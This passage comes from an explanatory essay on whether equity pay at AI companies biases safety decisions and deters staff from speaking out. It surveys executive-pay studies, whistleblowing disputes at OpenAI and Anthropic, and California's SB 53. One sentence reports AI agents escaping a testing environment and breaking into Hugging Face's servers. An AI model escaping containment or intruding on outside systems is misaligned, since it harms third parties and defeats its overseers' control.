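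believed odds of catastrophe = true odds × *e*^(−ψ*G*),

where *G* is the difference in utility between a safe release and a catastrophe, and ψ is the strength of the person's wishful thinking.

For the selfish employee in the previous section, *G* was 12.4 with the shares and would have been 10 without them. If ψ is 0.1, an arbitrary value, and the true risk is 10%, the employee would believe the risk was 3.9% without the shares and 3.1% with them. Most of the bias would come from the wish to stay alive, and the shares would add a little. If society's threshold for proceeding was 5%, the employee would wrongly think the release acceptable in either case.

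No laboratory has tested this model on outcomes nearly as bad as death. Participants in Engelmann's experiments also could not prevent a shock by recognising a pattern, whereas an AI company founder who recognises a danger can stop the release, and so has a practical reason to look for it. Engelmann and colleagues found that larger rewards for accuracy reduced wishful thinking only when extra effort made the evidence clearer. Fear of dying might therefore make a founder more careful about dangers that better tests can reveal, but do little to correct an optimistic guess about dangers that no current test can measure.

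## Has pay in shares made other industries less safe?

In most experiments on self-serving beliefs, people had a few dollars at stake and their mistakes did no harm. Executives of banks, food companies and drug makers have had millions of dollars in stock, and some of their decisions have hurt people. Their record is better evidence about large stakes, but it is harder to interpret because boards don't assign pay at random, as an experimenter can. A board that wants rapid growth may offer riskier pay and also hire a bolder chief executive, so the pay may not be the cause of any accidents that follow.

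### Stock options and product recalls

In *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) asked whether companies that pay their chief executives largely in stock options sell more unsafe products. They followed 386 chief executives from 2004 to 2011, all at companies supervised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The companies made either food and other consumer staples or medicines and medical devices, two sectors that accounted for over 85% of the recalls the FDA reported, according to *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages* (Morgenson, 2015). Some recalled products could have killed people, while others threatened only temporary or treatable harm.

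Wowak and colleagues calculated the share of each chief executive's pay that came from options over two years, then counted the company's recalls in the following year. Companies whose chief executives got more of their pay in options were more likely to have a recall and had more recalls overall. Raising options from 25% to 75% of pay made a later recall 35% more likely, according to a press article quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016). If a company had a 10% chance of a recall, that change would raise it to 13.5%.

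Wowak and colleagues argue that options, which cost their holders nothing when the share price falls, make chief executives favour aggressive decisions over thorough ones. This leads to more mistakes in designing, making and distributing products.

Options had less effect on long-serving chief executives, and almost none on founders. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015), a university news article about the research, reports the suggestion that founders care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. Founders also tend to own a lot of stock already. If a founder has $500 million in shares, a 10% fall in the price costs $50 million, so another $5 million in options hardly changes the founder's incentives. Recalls also depend partly on a company's decision to announce them. Founders who expect to take the blame may put off that decision, which would reduce the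 number of recalls without making the products any safer.

The result doesn't show that money has no influence on founders. It concerns options, and Anthropic's founders mostly own shares. Wowak and colleagues did not test restricted stock, which resembles the RSUs that AI companies now grant. Adam Wowak told Gilroy that restricted stock arguably gives executives a more balanced incentive, because they lose money when a gamble fails.

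The recalls came after the pay, so they can't have caused it, but something else might have caused both. A company launching many new products may pay in options because it wants to grow, and may have more recalls because more products can go wrong.

Chicago Booth's *Should you give your CEO stock options* describes a better test of causation by Shue and Townsend. Many companies raise their option grants only every two or three years, and in different years from one another, so the timing of an executive's raise depends largely on the company's schedule. Using pay plans from 1984 to 2010, Shue and Townsend compared executives who had just received a raise with others who had received theirs earlier. They found that increasing the value of new options by 10% made the company's share price 2% to 6% more volatile. This is good evidence that options cause executives to take somewhat more financial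 risk, but it doesn't show that options make products more dangerous. *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* notes that other studies disagree about the effect on financial risk.

### When a chemical turns out to cause cancer

Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, studied 143 companies in industries where many workers had handled a chemical that the US government later added to its list of carcinogens. They compared these companies with 341 others in related industries. The government added the chemicals in five different years between 1985 and 2004, and companies don't seem to have anticipated this, so the pay arrangements already in place were not a response to the newly recognized danger.

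A typical company faced possible legal claims worth about 5% of its assets. Boards quickly made new pay less dependent on the share price. Chief executives also exercised their options faster, cashing in over $1 million more than their counterparts at the other companies. But they still held shares and options from earlier years, and their total exposure to the share price did not clearly fall until the fourth year.

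Chief executives whose options gained most from a volatile share price did less to reduce their company's risk. They saved less cash, cut research spending less and were less likely to buy unrelated businesses to spread risk. By contrast, those whose wealth depended more on the share price reduced debt more and saved more cash. Options can therefore encourage risk when ordinary shares would encourage caution.

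Although the timing of the danger was close to random, chief executives were not randomly assigned their pay. Gormley and colleagues acknowledge that people who tolerate risk may have chosen to work at companies that pay in options. The results held after they accounted for each chief executive's age and time in the job and for the company's financial health, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

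The study also doesn't show whether any workers became safer. Saving cash and buying other businesses help a company survive lawsuits, but they don't prevent cancer. A large stake could give an executive a strong reason to protect the company from the consequences of a danger but little reason to remove the danger.

The boards in this study could change their chief executives' exposure within a few years. An AI company's board would find this much harder with a founder, whose exposure comes almost entirely from shares they already own, so changing their annual pay would make almost no difference.

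### Bankers before the 2008 crisis

The investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. Each bank's chief executive lost more than $900 million on paper, measured from the peak value of his shares. Many commentators concluded that pay could not have encouraged the banks' risk-taking, because nobody would knowingly gamble away so much of their own money.

In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) used official filings to add up how much the top five executives at each bank had already taken out in bonuses and share sales from 2000 to 2008. They compared the total with what the executives had owned at the start of that period.

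| Top five executives together (January 2009 dollars) | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net cash from selling shares and options | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value of remaining stock after the collapse | $29 million | Nothing |
| Total | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |
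| Gain over the period | $664 million | $413 million |

Shareholders who held on throughout the period lost most of their investment, but the executives came out far ahead. They kept all the bonuses they had received for profits that later turned into losses. Both banks made executives wait five years before selling much of their stock, but these executives had worked there so long that they could sell stock from older awards every year, and they did. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that this rewarded them for raising short-term profits even if it made a later collapse more likely.

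The study covers two banks that failed and has no comparison group. If executives at safer banks had similar pay, pay wouldn't explain why these two collapsed. Bebchuk and colleagues also acknowledge that an incentive to take excessive risks doesn't prove that the executives acted on it.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, compared 95 American banks. They calculated how much each chief executive would have gained at the end of 2006 if the bank's share price had risen by 1%. The median was about $500,000. They also measured how each bank's shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008.

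Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks did worse when their chief executives had larger holdings, which suggests that the holdings did not make them more careful. A bank whose chief executive had nearly five times as much to gain from a 1% rise in the share price had a return 9.6 percentage points lower, after allowing for the bank's size and some other differences. With the same allowances, banks whose chief executives had more options or larger cash bonuses did no worse. The incentives of the next four executives had no clear relation to the bank's performance either.

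The chief executives lost an average of $31 million on their shares, and the median loss was about $5 million. More than three quarters of them reported no sales of the shares they had owned at the end of 2006, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that any had hedged against a fall. They conclude that the executives took risks they believed were good for shareholders.

Large holdings may not have caused the poor returns. Banks that took more risk during the boom probably saw their share prices rise faster, which would have made their chief executives' stakes larger. Fahlenbrach and Stulz allowed for each bank's return in 2006, but a stake could reflect many years of earlier gains. The percentage of a bank that its chief executive owned doesn't rise with the share price, and it had no clear relation to the bank's return.

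### How both accounts can be true

The two studies measure gains and losses over different periods. For example, a banker might have owned $10 million of shares in 2000 and received more each year. By the end of 2006, she had sold $20 million worth and still held $30 million, which she lost in the crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz would count a $30 million loss, while Bebchuk and colleagues would count a $10 million gain.

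Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, had holdings worth about $301 million in 2000. By the time Lehman collapsed, he had taken out about $523 million and lost $931 million on paper from the peak. He had a strong incentive to keep Lehman alive, since he would have been much richer if it had survived, but he still profited from his years in charge even though it failed.

Both studies conclude that the bankers didn't see the collapse coming. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that an executive can accept a higher chance of disaster at some unknown date without expecting it soon. The bankers could also have sincerely underestimated the risk because their pay gave them a reason to, like the mortgage managers who bought houses during the boom. Neither study can show whether this happened, because neither measured what executives believed or what they would have believed with different pay.

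The results do undermine one common defence of equity, that it makes executives careful by aligning their interests with shareholders'. Bank shareholders don't bear all the losses from a failure, partly because the government insures deposits. An executive can therefore act in shareholders' interests and still take risks that are bad for everyone else.

### Options for staff at companies that misreport

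Ordinary employees may know about a problem that executives want to hide. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) asked whether companies that publish false accounts use stock options to keep their staff quiet. False accounts usually make a company look more successful than it is, which raises its share price, so employees with options benefit as long as nobody exposes the fraud.

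The study covered 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. The finance magazine CFO reports that, from the start of the alleged misreporting until its discovery, these companies granted ordinary staff options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, versus 1.62% at comparison companies. Fortune (2017) reports a smaller increase, 14%, apparently based on a different comparison. Companies that granted more options while misreporting were less likely to face whistleblower allegations.

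In a published discussion of the paper, Richard Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects." A company with an inflated share price may grant more options because they are a cheap way to attract staff, without meaning to buy anyone's silence. Most of its employees may not know that the accounts are false. The sample also omits undiscovered frauds, which could include the cases where options were most effective at keeping people quiet.

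*How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* presents the argument that employees who own stock have a reason to report fraud before it destroys the company. But it also cites research suggesting that both options and freely sellable stock reduce whistleblowing. Outsiders may partly make up for employees' silence. Research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) suggests that monitors pay more attention to a company's financial reporting when its staff receive large equity grants.

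### How similar are AI companies?

Product recalls happen often enough for researchers to compare hundreds of chief executives. Banking crises are rarer, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied 95 banks but only one crisis. Every bank in their sample made a profit in 2006. Anyone who studied those banks that year would have found no losses to link to pay, even though the banks already held many of the loans that later caused their losses. AI companies have not yet caused a catastrophe, so we can't tell from their record whether large stakes have made one more likely.

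A company that sells a dangerous product usually pays for some of the harm through lost sales and lawsuits, which gives its shareholders a reason to prevent accidents. That reason is weaker for an AI catastrophe too large for the company to pay for, so equity may be more dangerous in AI than the evidence from recalls suggests. It may also be less dangerous, because executives who sell contaminated food or bankrupt a bank don't usually risk their own lives, as an AI founder might.

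Most harm from AI will probably be less extreme. A model might give bad medical advice or help a criminal break into a company's network. Such harms can happen repeatedly, the world survives them, and victims can sometimes sue. They are much more like the defects that lead to product recalls, so research on recalls is a better guide to how equity affects this kind of safety.

The best evidence that pay causes risk-taking is about options, but new employees at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly receive RSUs, and early Anthropic employees' options now behave almost like shares. These employees' equity therefore probably encourages less risk-taking than the recall study suggests.

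The study of Bear Stearns and Lehman is more relevant to people who sell some of their shares along the way. At each bank, the executives as a group sold more shares from 2000 to 2007 than they still held in 2008. Anthropic's founders have sold only a small part of theirs, so for now they have more in common with the bank chief executives who held on to their shares. Among those chief executives, the ones with the most money at stake did not run safer banks.

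## Has equity kept staff from speaking out or leaving?

Executives decide how much risk an AI company takes, but its staff can object, warn outsiders or resign. Any of these can cost them their unvested equity. Staff normally keep vested shares, although OpenAI once threatened to cancel them. In other industries, companies that published false financial accounts faced fewer whistleblower allegations when they gave ordinary staff more stock options. Several disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023 offer more direct evidence.

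### The revolt at OpenAI in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. He returned five days after his dismissal, and all but one of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

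Many staff expected to sell shares. The Information had reported that the investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer at a valuation of at least $80 billion, more than 60 times OpenAI's annualized revenue. Investors had bought employees' shares at a valuation of $27 billion about six months earlier, so someone whose shares were worth $1 million then could now expect nearly $3 million. If Altman's dismissal had scared off the buyers, the staff would have lost the chance to sell at that price.

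The pending sale is well documented, but its effect on the staff is inferred. Meeting the letter's demands would have protected the value of their shares. Staff who carried out the threat to leave would have lost their unvested equity, but Microsoft had offered them all jobs, and its chief technology officer had promised to match their pay. Signing therefore carried fairly little financial risk and could protect a valuable stake.

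Still, the sale can't explain every signature. OpenAI had about 375 employees at the start of 2023, so at least 300 of the signers had probably worked there for less than a year. New staff at the time had to wait twelve months for any equity to vest, so these signers had no vested shares to sell, though they might have hoped to profit later.

The staff also had reasons to distrust the board, which gave them no examples of Altman's alleged dishonesty. In the letter, employees called the board incapable of overseeing OpenAI and accused it of telling executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. An employee without shares might well have signed after hearing that.

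Helen Toner, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, said on a TED podcast in May 2024 that staff had come to believe the company would collapse unless he returned. She said some wanted the money from the tender offer, others cared about their team, their job or their work, and people were afraid to oppose Altman. Toner had been on the losing side, but her account is plausible because it doesn't attribute the revolt to money alone.

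Once most of their colleagues had signed, anyone who refused would have stood out. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI safety researcher, said he refused. The following spring, OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said the company questioned him beforehand about his team's loyalty and what he had done during the revolt, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. He also said the company told him he was being dismissed instead of warned because of a memo he had written about security. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised led to his dismissal.

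Equity didn't silence the staff in this case. If it had any effect, it encouraged them to speak out for their chief executive and against the board that was supposed to supervise him. Money was probably one motive among several.

### OpenAI's threat to vested shares

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had put former employees' vested equity at risk if they wouldn't promise not to criticise it. The papers employees signed when they joined required them to sign a "general release", an agreement giving up legal claims against the company, within 60 days of leaving. If they didn't, OpenAI could cancel their equity units, including vested ones.

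The release that OpenAI sent to departing staff also contained a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and it barred anyone who signed from revealing that promise. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether former staff who didn't criticise OpenAI were satisfied or had signed the release.

In two cases that Piper reviewed, the deadline was seven days rather than 60, which left little time to find a lawyer. Most former employees gave in, Piper reported in a follow-up story quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. When one of them refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and warned instead that it could prevent him from selling it. Staff could sell their units only in tenders that the company organised, so being excluded from them could have made his equity worthless to him for years.

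Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it neared human-level AI. He refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement and was prepared to lose his vested equity as a result. The equity was worth about $1.7 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, and losing it would have left them with about $300,000. OpenAI's valuation has since risen about tenfold, so even after dilution by new shares, the refusal could have cost him several times $1.7 million.

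Kokotajlo's refusal shows that some people will risk most of their wealth to be able to speak. The people who signed are better evidence of the threat's usual effect, though many of them may have had no criticism to make. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year earlier, said publicly that he signed only to avoid losing his vested equity. His account is direct evidence that OpenAI used equity to get a promise of silence that he wouldn't otherwise have given.

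Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that, after Piper's first article, Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Piper then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. His signature doesn't prove that he knew, because chief executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read. But even if OpenAI never took back any equity, the threat could still work, because people who signed the exit agreements to protect their equity gave the company no reason to cancel it.

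Later that month, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the promise. Kokotajlo could therefore keep his equity.

In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism of risks, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. Hilton and Kokotajlo signed by name, but all four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. OpenAI had promised not to take away their vested equity, but they could still lose their unvested equity if they lost their jobs. They may have stayed anonymous for fear of losing money, but people without shares also hide their names when they criticise an employer.

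Senator Schatz and other US senators wrote to OpenAI, noting that the company required its suppliers to have strict rules against retaliation and asking whether it followed the same rules itself.

### Anthropic's promises of silence

Anthropic had also asked some departing employees to promise not to criticise it, as part of severance agreements that offered money or other benefits in return. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made the practice public in July 2024, about six weeks after OpenAI's reversal.

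Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had routinely used such terms in a narrow set of cases, had recognised that they conflicted with its mission, and was removing them. He said Anthropic would not enforce the old promises and welcomed criticism of its safety work from people who had made them. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that some earlier agreements had been unclear about this. Habryka disputed that they were unclear, saying the agreements he had seen clearly required secrecy. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one, confirmed that his had explicitly barred him from discussing its existence or terms.

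OpenAI and Anthropic both gave departing employees a financial reason to agree not to criticize them. Those who refused at Anthropic lost a severance offer, whereas those who refused at OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned. No evidence has emerged that Anthropic threatened anyone's vested equity, but its agreements show that a company could restrict criticism without using shares.

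### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who worked on the early training of AI models, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. New staff there must stay six months before any equity vests. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*.

The size of his grant isn't public. If it was the same as the 34,000 RSUs that Lena, the hypothetical recent hire, received that spring, an eighth of them would have vested after six months. That eighth would have been worth about $250,000 at the price investors were then paying and about $350,000 at the IPO price. He would have given it up by leaving two months early, but he would have lost the other seven eighths even if he had waited for it to vest, so the cliff added relatively little to the total cost of leaving.

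Coxon, who had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI, wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff did not fully grasp how much was at stake. Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were trying to build superintelligence first because they trusted themselves more than their rivals.

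He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. But he worried about what it might do later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also thought that Anthropic's staff were sometimes too afraid of OpenAI and China, and that this fear helped them justify pushing ahead. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate for the pressure it was under, but didn't call it fake.

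Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI. He urged researchers at AI companies to consider demanding different conditions, and a general slowdown would probably make those shares less valuable, so his warning went against his remaining financial interest. But it also made him famous, since his post drew more than 115 million views, and some people value attention more than money. The shares may also have made it easier for him to resign, because he had something to fall back on.

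Axios contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably when their stock had already vested. They would then have given up less money by leaving, but that doesn't make their warnings less sincere. Long-serving employees also had more time to see problems and more knowledge to base a warning on.

The best-known people to leave OpenAI in 2024 had also been there for years. They included two co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, and Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with Sutskever. Leike publicly accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of products. These leavers could expect OpenAI's shares to keep rising, so they left despite the reason to stay that any unvested equity would have given them. Fortune (2024) reports that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left in the few months up to that August.

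Some staff who left could replace their equity, since Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic and Sutskever founded his own AI company. Coxon said he was leaving the industry, which normally means giving up more money.

Kokotajlo gave other explanations for why people who stayed kept silent. In an August interview with Fortune (2024), he described a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of human-level AI. He said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained more influence over what researchers could publish. Such limits on publishing may keep researchers silent whether or not they own shares.

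Employees with shares have also spoken openly while keeping their jobs. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Both men made these public statements shortly before investors were expected to set a price for the company. Anthropic was expected to list its shares within months, and Nolan reports that it was aiming for mid-October.

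Their statements are strong evidence that equity doesn't prevent all criticism. But neither man accused Anthropic of releasing a particular model that was too dangerous. Such an accusation could have delayed a product and hurt the share price more than a warning about the whole industry. Outsiders can't tell whether staff have stayed silent on this because they have seen no such release or because they have too much to lose.

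Nolan also reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. A slowdown at every company would cost each signer less than one at their employer alone. Signing with hundreds of colleagues is also safer than objecting alone.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped the company investigate an incident that summer in which its AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development platform. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit outside evaluator, to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

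OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons.

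The researchers published their own account on October 8. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said they believed they had stayed within the mandates of their jobs when they dealt with outsiders. Each described a different situation:

| Researcher | The researcher's account |
|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | OpenAI told him that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. |
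| Jasmine Wang | OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. |
| Mikita Balesni | He had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable to people. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. |

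Balesni said he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. An internal OpenAI memo quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) praised their safety work and said the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. All three had posted publicly in September about safety or slowing AI development. The timing is consistent with retaliation but doesn't prove it. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July letter, and the company evidently didn't dismiss people just for signing.

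Outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. The researchers have given much more detail, but they are defending their reputations, and OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish details about former staff.

Neither side has said publicly what happened to the researchers' equity. Under the usual terms, they would have kept their vested shares and forfeited the rest. Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025, so if she received an ordinary four-year grant then, more than half would still have been unvested. An employee with the $6 million grant used earlier to compare vesting rules would lose nearly $4.4 million if dismissed after 13 months.

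Korbak and colleagues warned that their dismissal had made people they used to work with afraid to speak and unsure what the company allowed. If they are right, the risk of losing equity would make that fear worse. They gave no evidence of how many people had fallen silent, and they didn't mention shares, so the effect of equity here is an inference.

### What the law protects

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or within their company. The Right to Warn letter called ordinary protections insufficient because many of the dangers that worry safety researchers involve nothing illegal. California partly filled this gap with SB 53, which covers the most capable AI models and took effect in January 2026.

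California's SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that their company has violated SB 53 or poses "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company can't use a contract to prevent these reports or retaliate against employees who make them. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

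Ruth would qualify under SB 53 because she tests models for danger. Coxon might not have, because he trained models and his warning about a race was probably too broad. He also posted the warning on social media, which SB 53 doesn't cover.

The law probably doesn't protect staff who talk to an outside evaluator such as METR either. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group on law and AI, who said that existing law protects California whistleblowers who report internally or to the government, but not those who go to the press or private third parties. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Companies do need to protect their secrets, but an employee may trust an outside evaluator to understand a technical danger better than a government office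 would.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law, protects employees of companies listed on a stock exchange when they report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Since Anthropic's IPO, its staff have been able to rely on the act if they reasonably believe that the company has misled investors about the safety of its models. The act doesn't protect warnings about danger in general.

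The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect employees and contractors who report serious AI dangers or violations to federal authorities, Congress or their own company. Those who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement, twice their lost pay, and damages. The bill would also stop companies from making staff sign these rights away. Like SB 53, it would not generally protect people who go to the press.

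Losing unvested equity is not in itself retaliation. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), California's Supreme Court held that a former employee who forfeited shares by resigning before they vested had not earned them, because he had agreed to stay until a set date. A safety researcher who resigns in protest would therefore usually have no claim to unvested shares, however serious the danger. The main exception would be if the company had retaliated by making working conditions so intolerable that a court treated the resignation as a dismissal.

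If a company dismisses someone, or cancels a grant, because of a legally protected report, a court would probably treat the lost shares as part of the harm, since they are part of the employee's pay. SB 53 doesn't mention equity. The employee would still have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. Under SB 53, the company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons anyway. A court would also have to decide how many shares would have vested and what they were worth, which could be difficult when share prices move as quickly as they have at AI companies.

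Suppose Ruth has $3 million in unvested units and believes her company is about to release a catastrophically dangerous model. If she reports it to the attorney general and the company fires her for it, she may be able to recover the value of her units by suing. If she resigns and warns the public, she will probably lose all $3 million.

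## Should safety researchers own shares in the company they assess?

Safety researchers who resign over a dangerous model usually give up their unvested shares, and the law rarely helps them get the shares back. A company could avoid this problem by paying them in cash instead, as Adam Scholl proposed in a September 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*.

Scholl observed that the people who decide whether a new model is safe, like nearly everyone else at the AI companies, receive much of their pay in equity, so they could lose a lot of money by raising concerns. He thought companies could avoid this conflict of interest by paying risk evaluators in cash. One commenter valued the proposal partly because it looks easy to carry out, so outsiders could learn something about companies' priorities from whether they adopt it.

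The companies have mostly continued to pay in shares. OpenAI was still offering equity to its head of preparedness in December 2025.

### Objections to cash

Some commenters worried about the expense. One estimated that the large AI companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. Replacing the equity of a thousand such people would cost nearly $600 million a year. Others replied that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks. For 50 people, replacing it would cost about $30 million, or $75 million at OpenAI's more recent average of $1.5 million in stock per worker. Anthropic's annualized revenue is now about $67 billion, so it could easily afford this.

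Equal pay is harder to define. Omar, the hypothetical early hire, received options on $2 million worth of shares that later became worth $55 million. If he had taken $2 million in cash, he would have missed almost all of that gain but avoided the risk of ending up with nothing. Staff who expect the shares to rise will see cash of the same value as a pay cut.

Paying safety researchers in cash instead of shares would reduce their financial bias but not remove it, because salaries can also bias people: a researcher who annoys the company may lose her job. Ruth, the hypothetical safety researcher, had $4.5 million in shares after her company's tender offer. If a delayed release lowered the share price by 9%, she would lose about $400,000, even if nobody blamed her for the delay. If she held cash instead, the delay would cost her nothing. If the company dismissed her, she would lose her salary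 and $3 million in unvested shares. If it had been paying her original $2 million grant in cash over four years, she would lose her salary and $1 million of the grant.

Another commenter, who favoured cash on balance, thought the best argument for shares was that they make a warning more credible. An evaluator who owns shares and still calls for a delay is giving up money, so colleagues have more reason to listen. Colleagues may also see the evaluator as one of them, and more willingly accept a decision that costs everyone a lot. Someone replied that if a company's response to a risk estimate depends on how loyal the evaluator seems, its process is broken. The commenter agreed, but expected companies' actual processes to be broken.

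Shares probably help an evaluator persuade colleagues. They are less useful with the public, since many people already suspect that warnings about extinction are advertising. They also add credibility only if the evaluator decides to warn people, and Scholl worries that the shares could prevent that decision.

A company that paid evaluators differently would have to decide who counts as an evaluator, and some of the people with the most influence over a release might not have "safety" in their job title. Researchers would also find it harder to move in and out of the role.

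### Why Joe Carlsmith accepted the shares

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI, Claude. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. In the essay announcing his move, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at more than 10% and wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

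Scholl asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking equity. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He wrote that shares could bias a safety evaluation and could also give their owner a straightforward reason to prefer something that was bad for the world. He thought refusing them would solve much of the problem.

He accepted the shares anyway, partly because he might give the money away. He guessed that people who share his charitable aims should be glad, on balance, that various Anthropic employees had accepted equity, though this depended on how much they gave and to whom. He also wanted security, the freedom to change careers or pay for his own projects, and the means to help his family and perhaps raise children. He planned to live so that he would be comfortable if he quit or the shares fell, and to reconsider as he learned more about the job.

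Carlsmith was unusually open about his selfish reasons. But his plan leaves a shareholder to judge when the conflict has become too serious, and the shares could bias that judgment too. Giving up the shares also becomes more expensive as their value rises, and Anthropic's valuation more than quadrupled between its tender offer in April 2026 and its IPO that November.

Another Anthropic employee in the discussion said that equity had very little effect on their decisions. They had made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity, and could not remember ever thinking about the share price when arguing for something that would cost the company money. They believed their friends, colleagues and secure, prestigious job biased them far more.

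Someone answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. The experiments on self-serving beliefs support this, since agents who advised buyers greatly underestimated how much their role had biased them. But in the same experiments, people's beliefs depended more on which side they represented than on how they earned their fee, which supports the employee's view that loyalty is the bigger problem.

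### Four pay policies

Carlsmith distinguished several questions in the debate: whether anyone at an AI company should hold equity, whether safety staff should receive cash of equal value instead, whether they should earn less, and whether they should feel pressure to refuse shares.

| Policy | Who would still own shares | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| No equity for anyone | Nobody, once staff had sold what they already own | The company |
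| Cash of equal value for safety staff | Executives and other staff | The company, but much less |
| Lower pay for safety staff | Everyone, unless the cut removed all equity | Safety staff |
| Voluntary refusal | Everyone who didn't volunteer | The volunteers |

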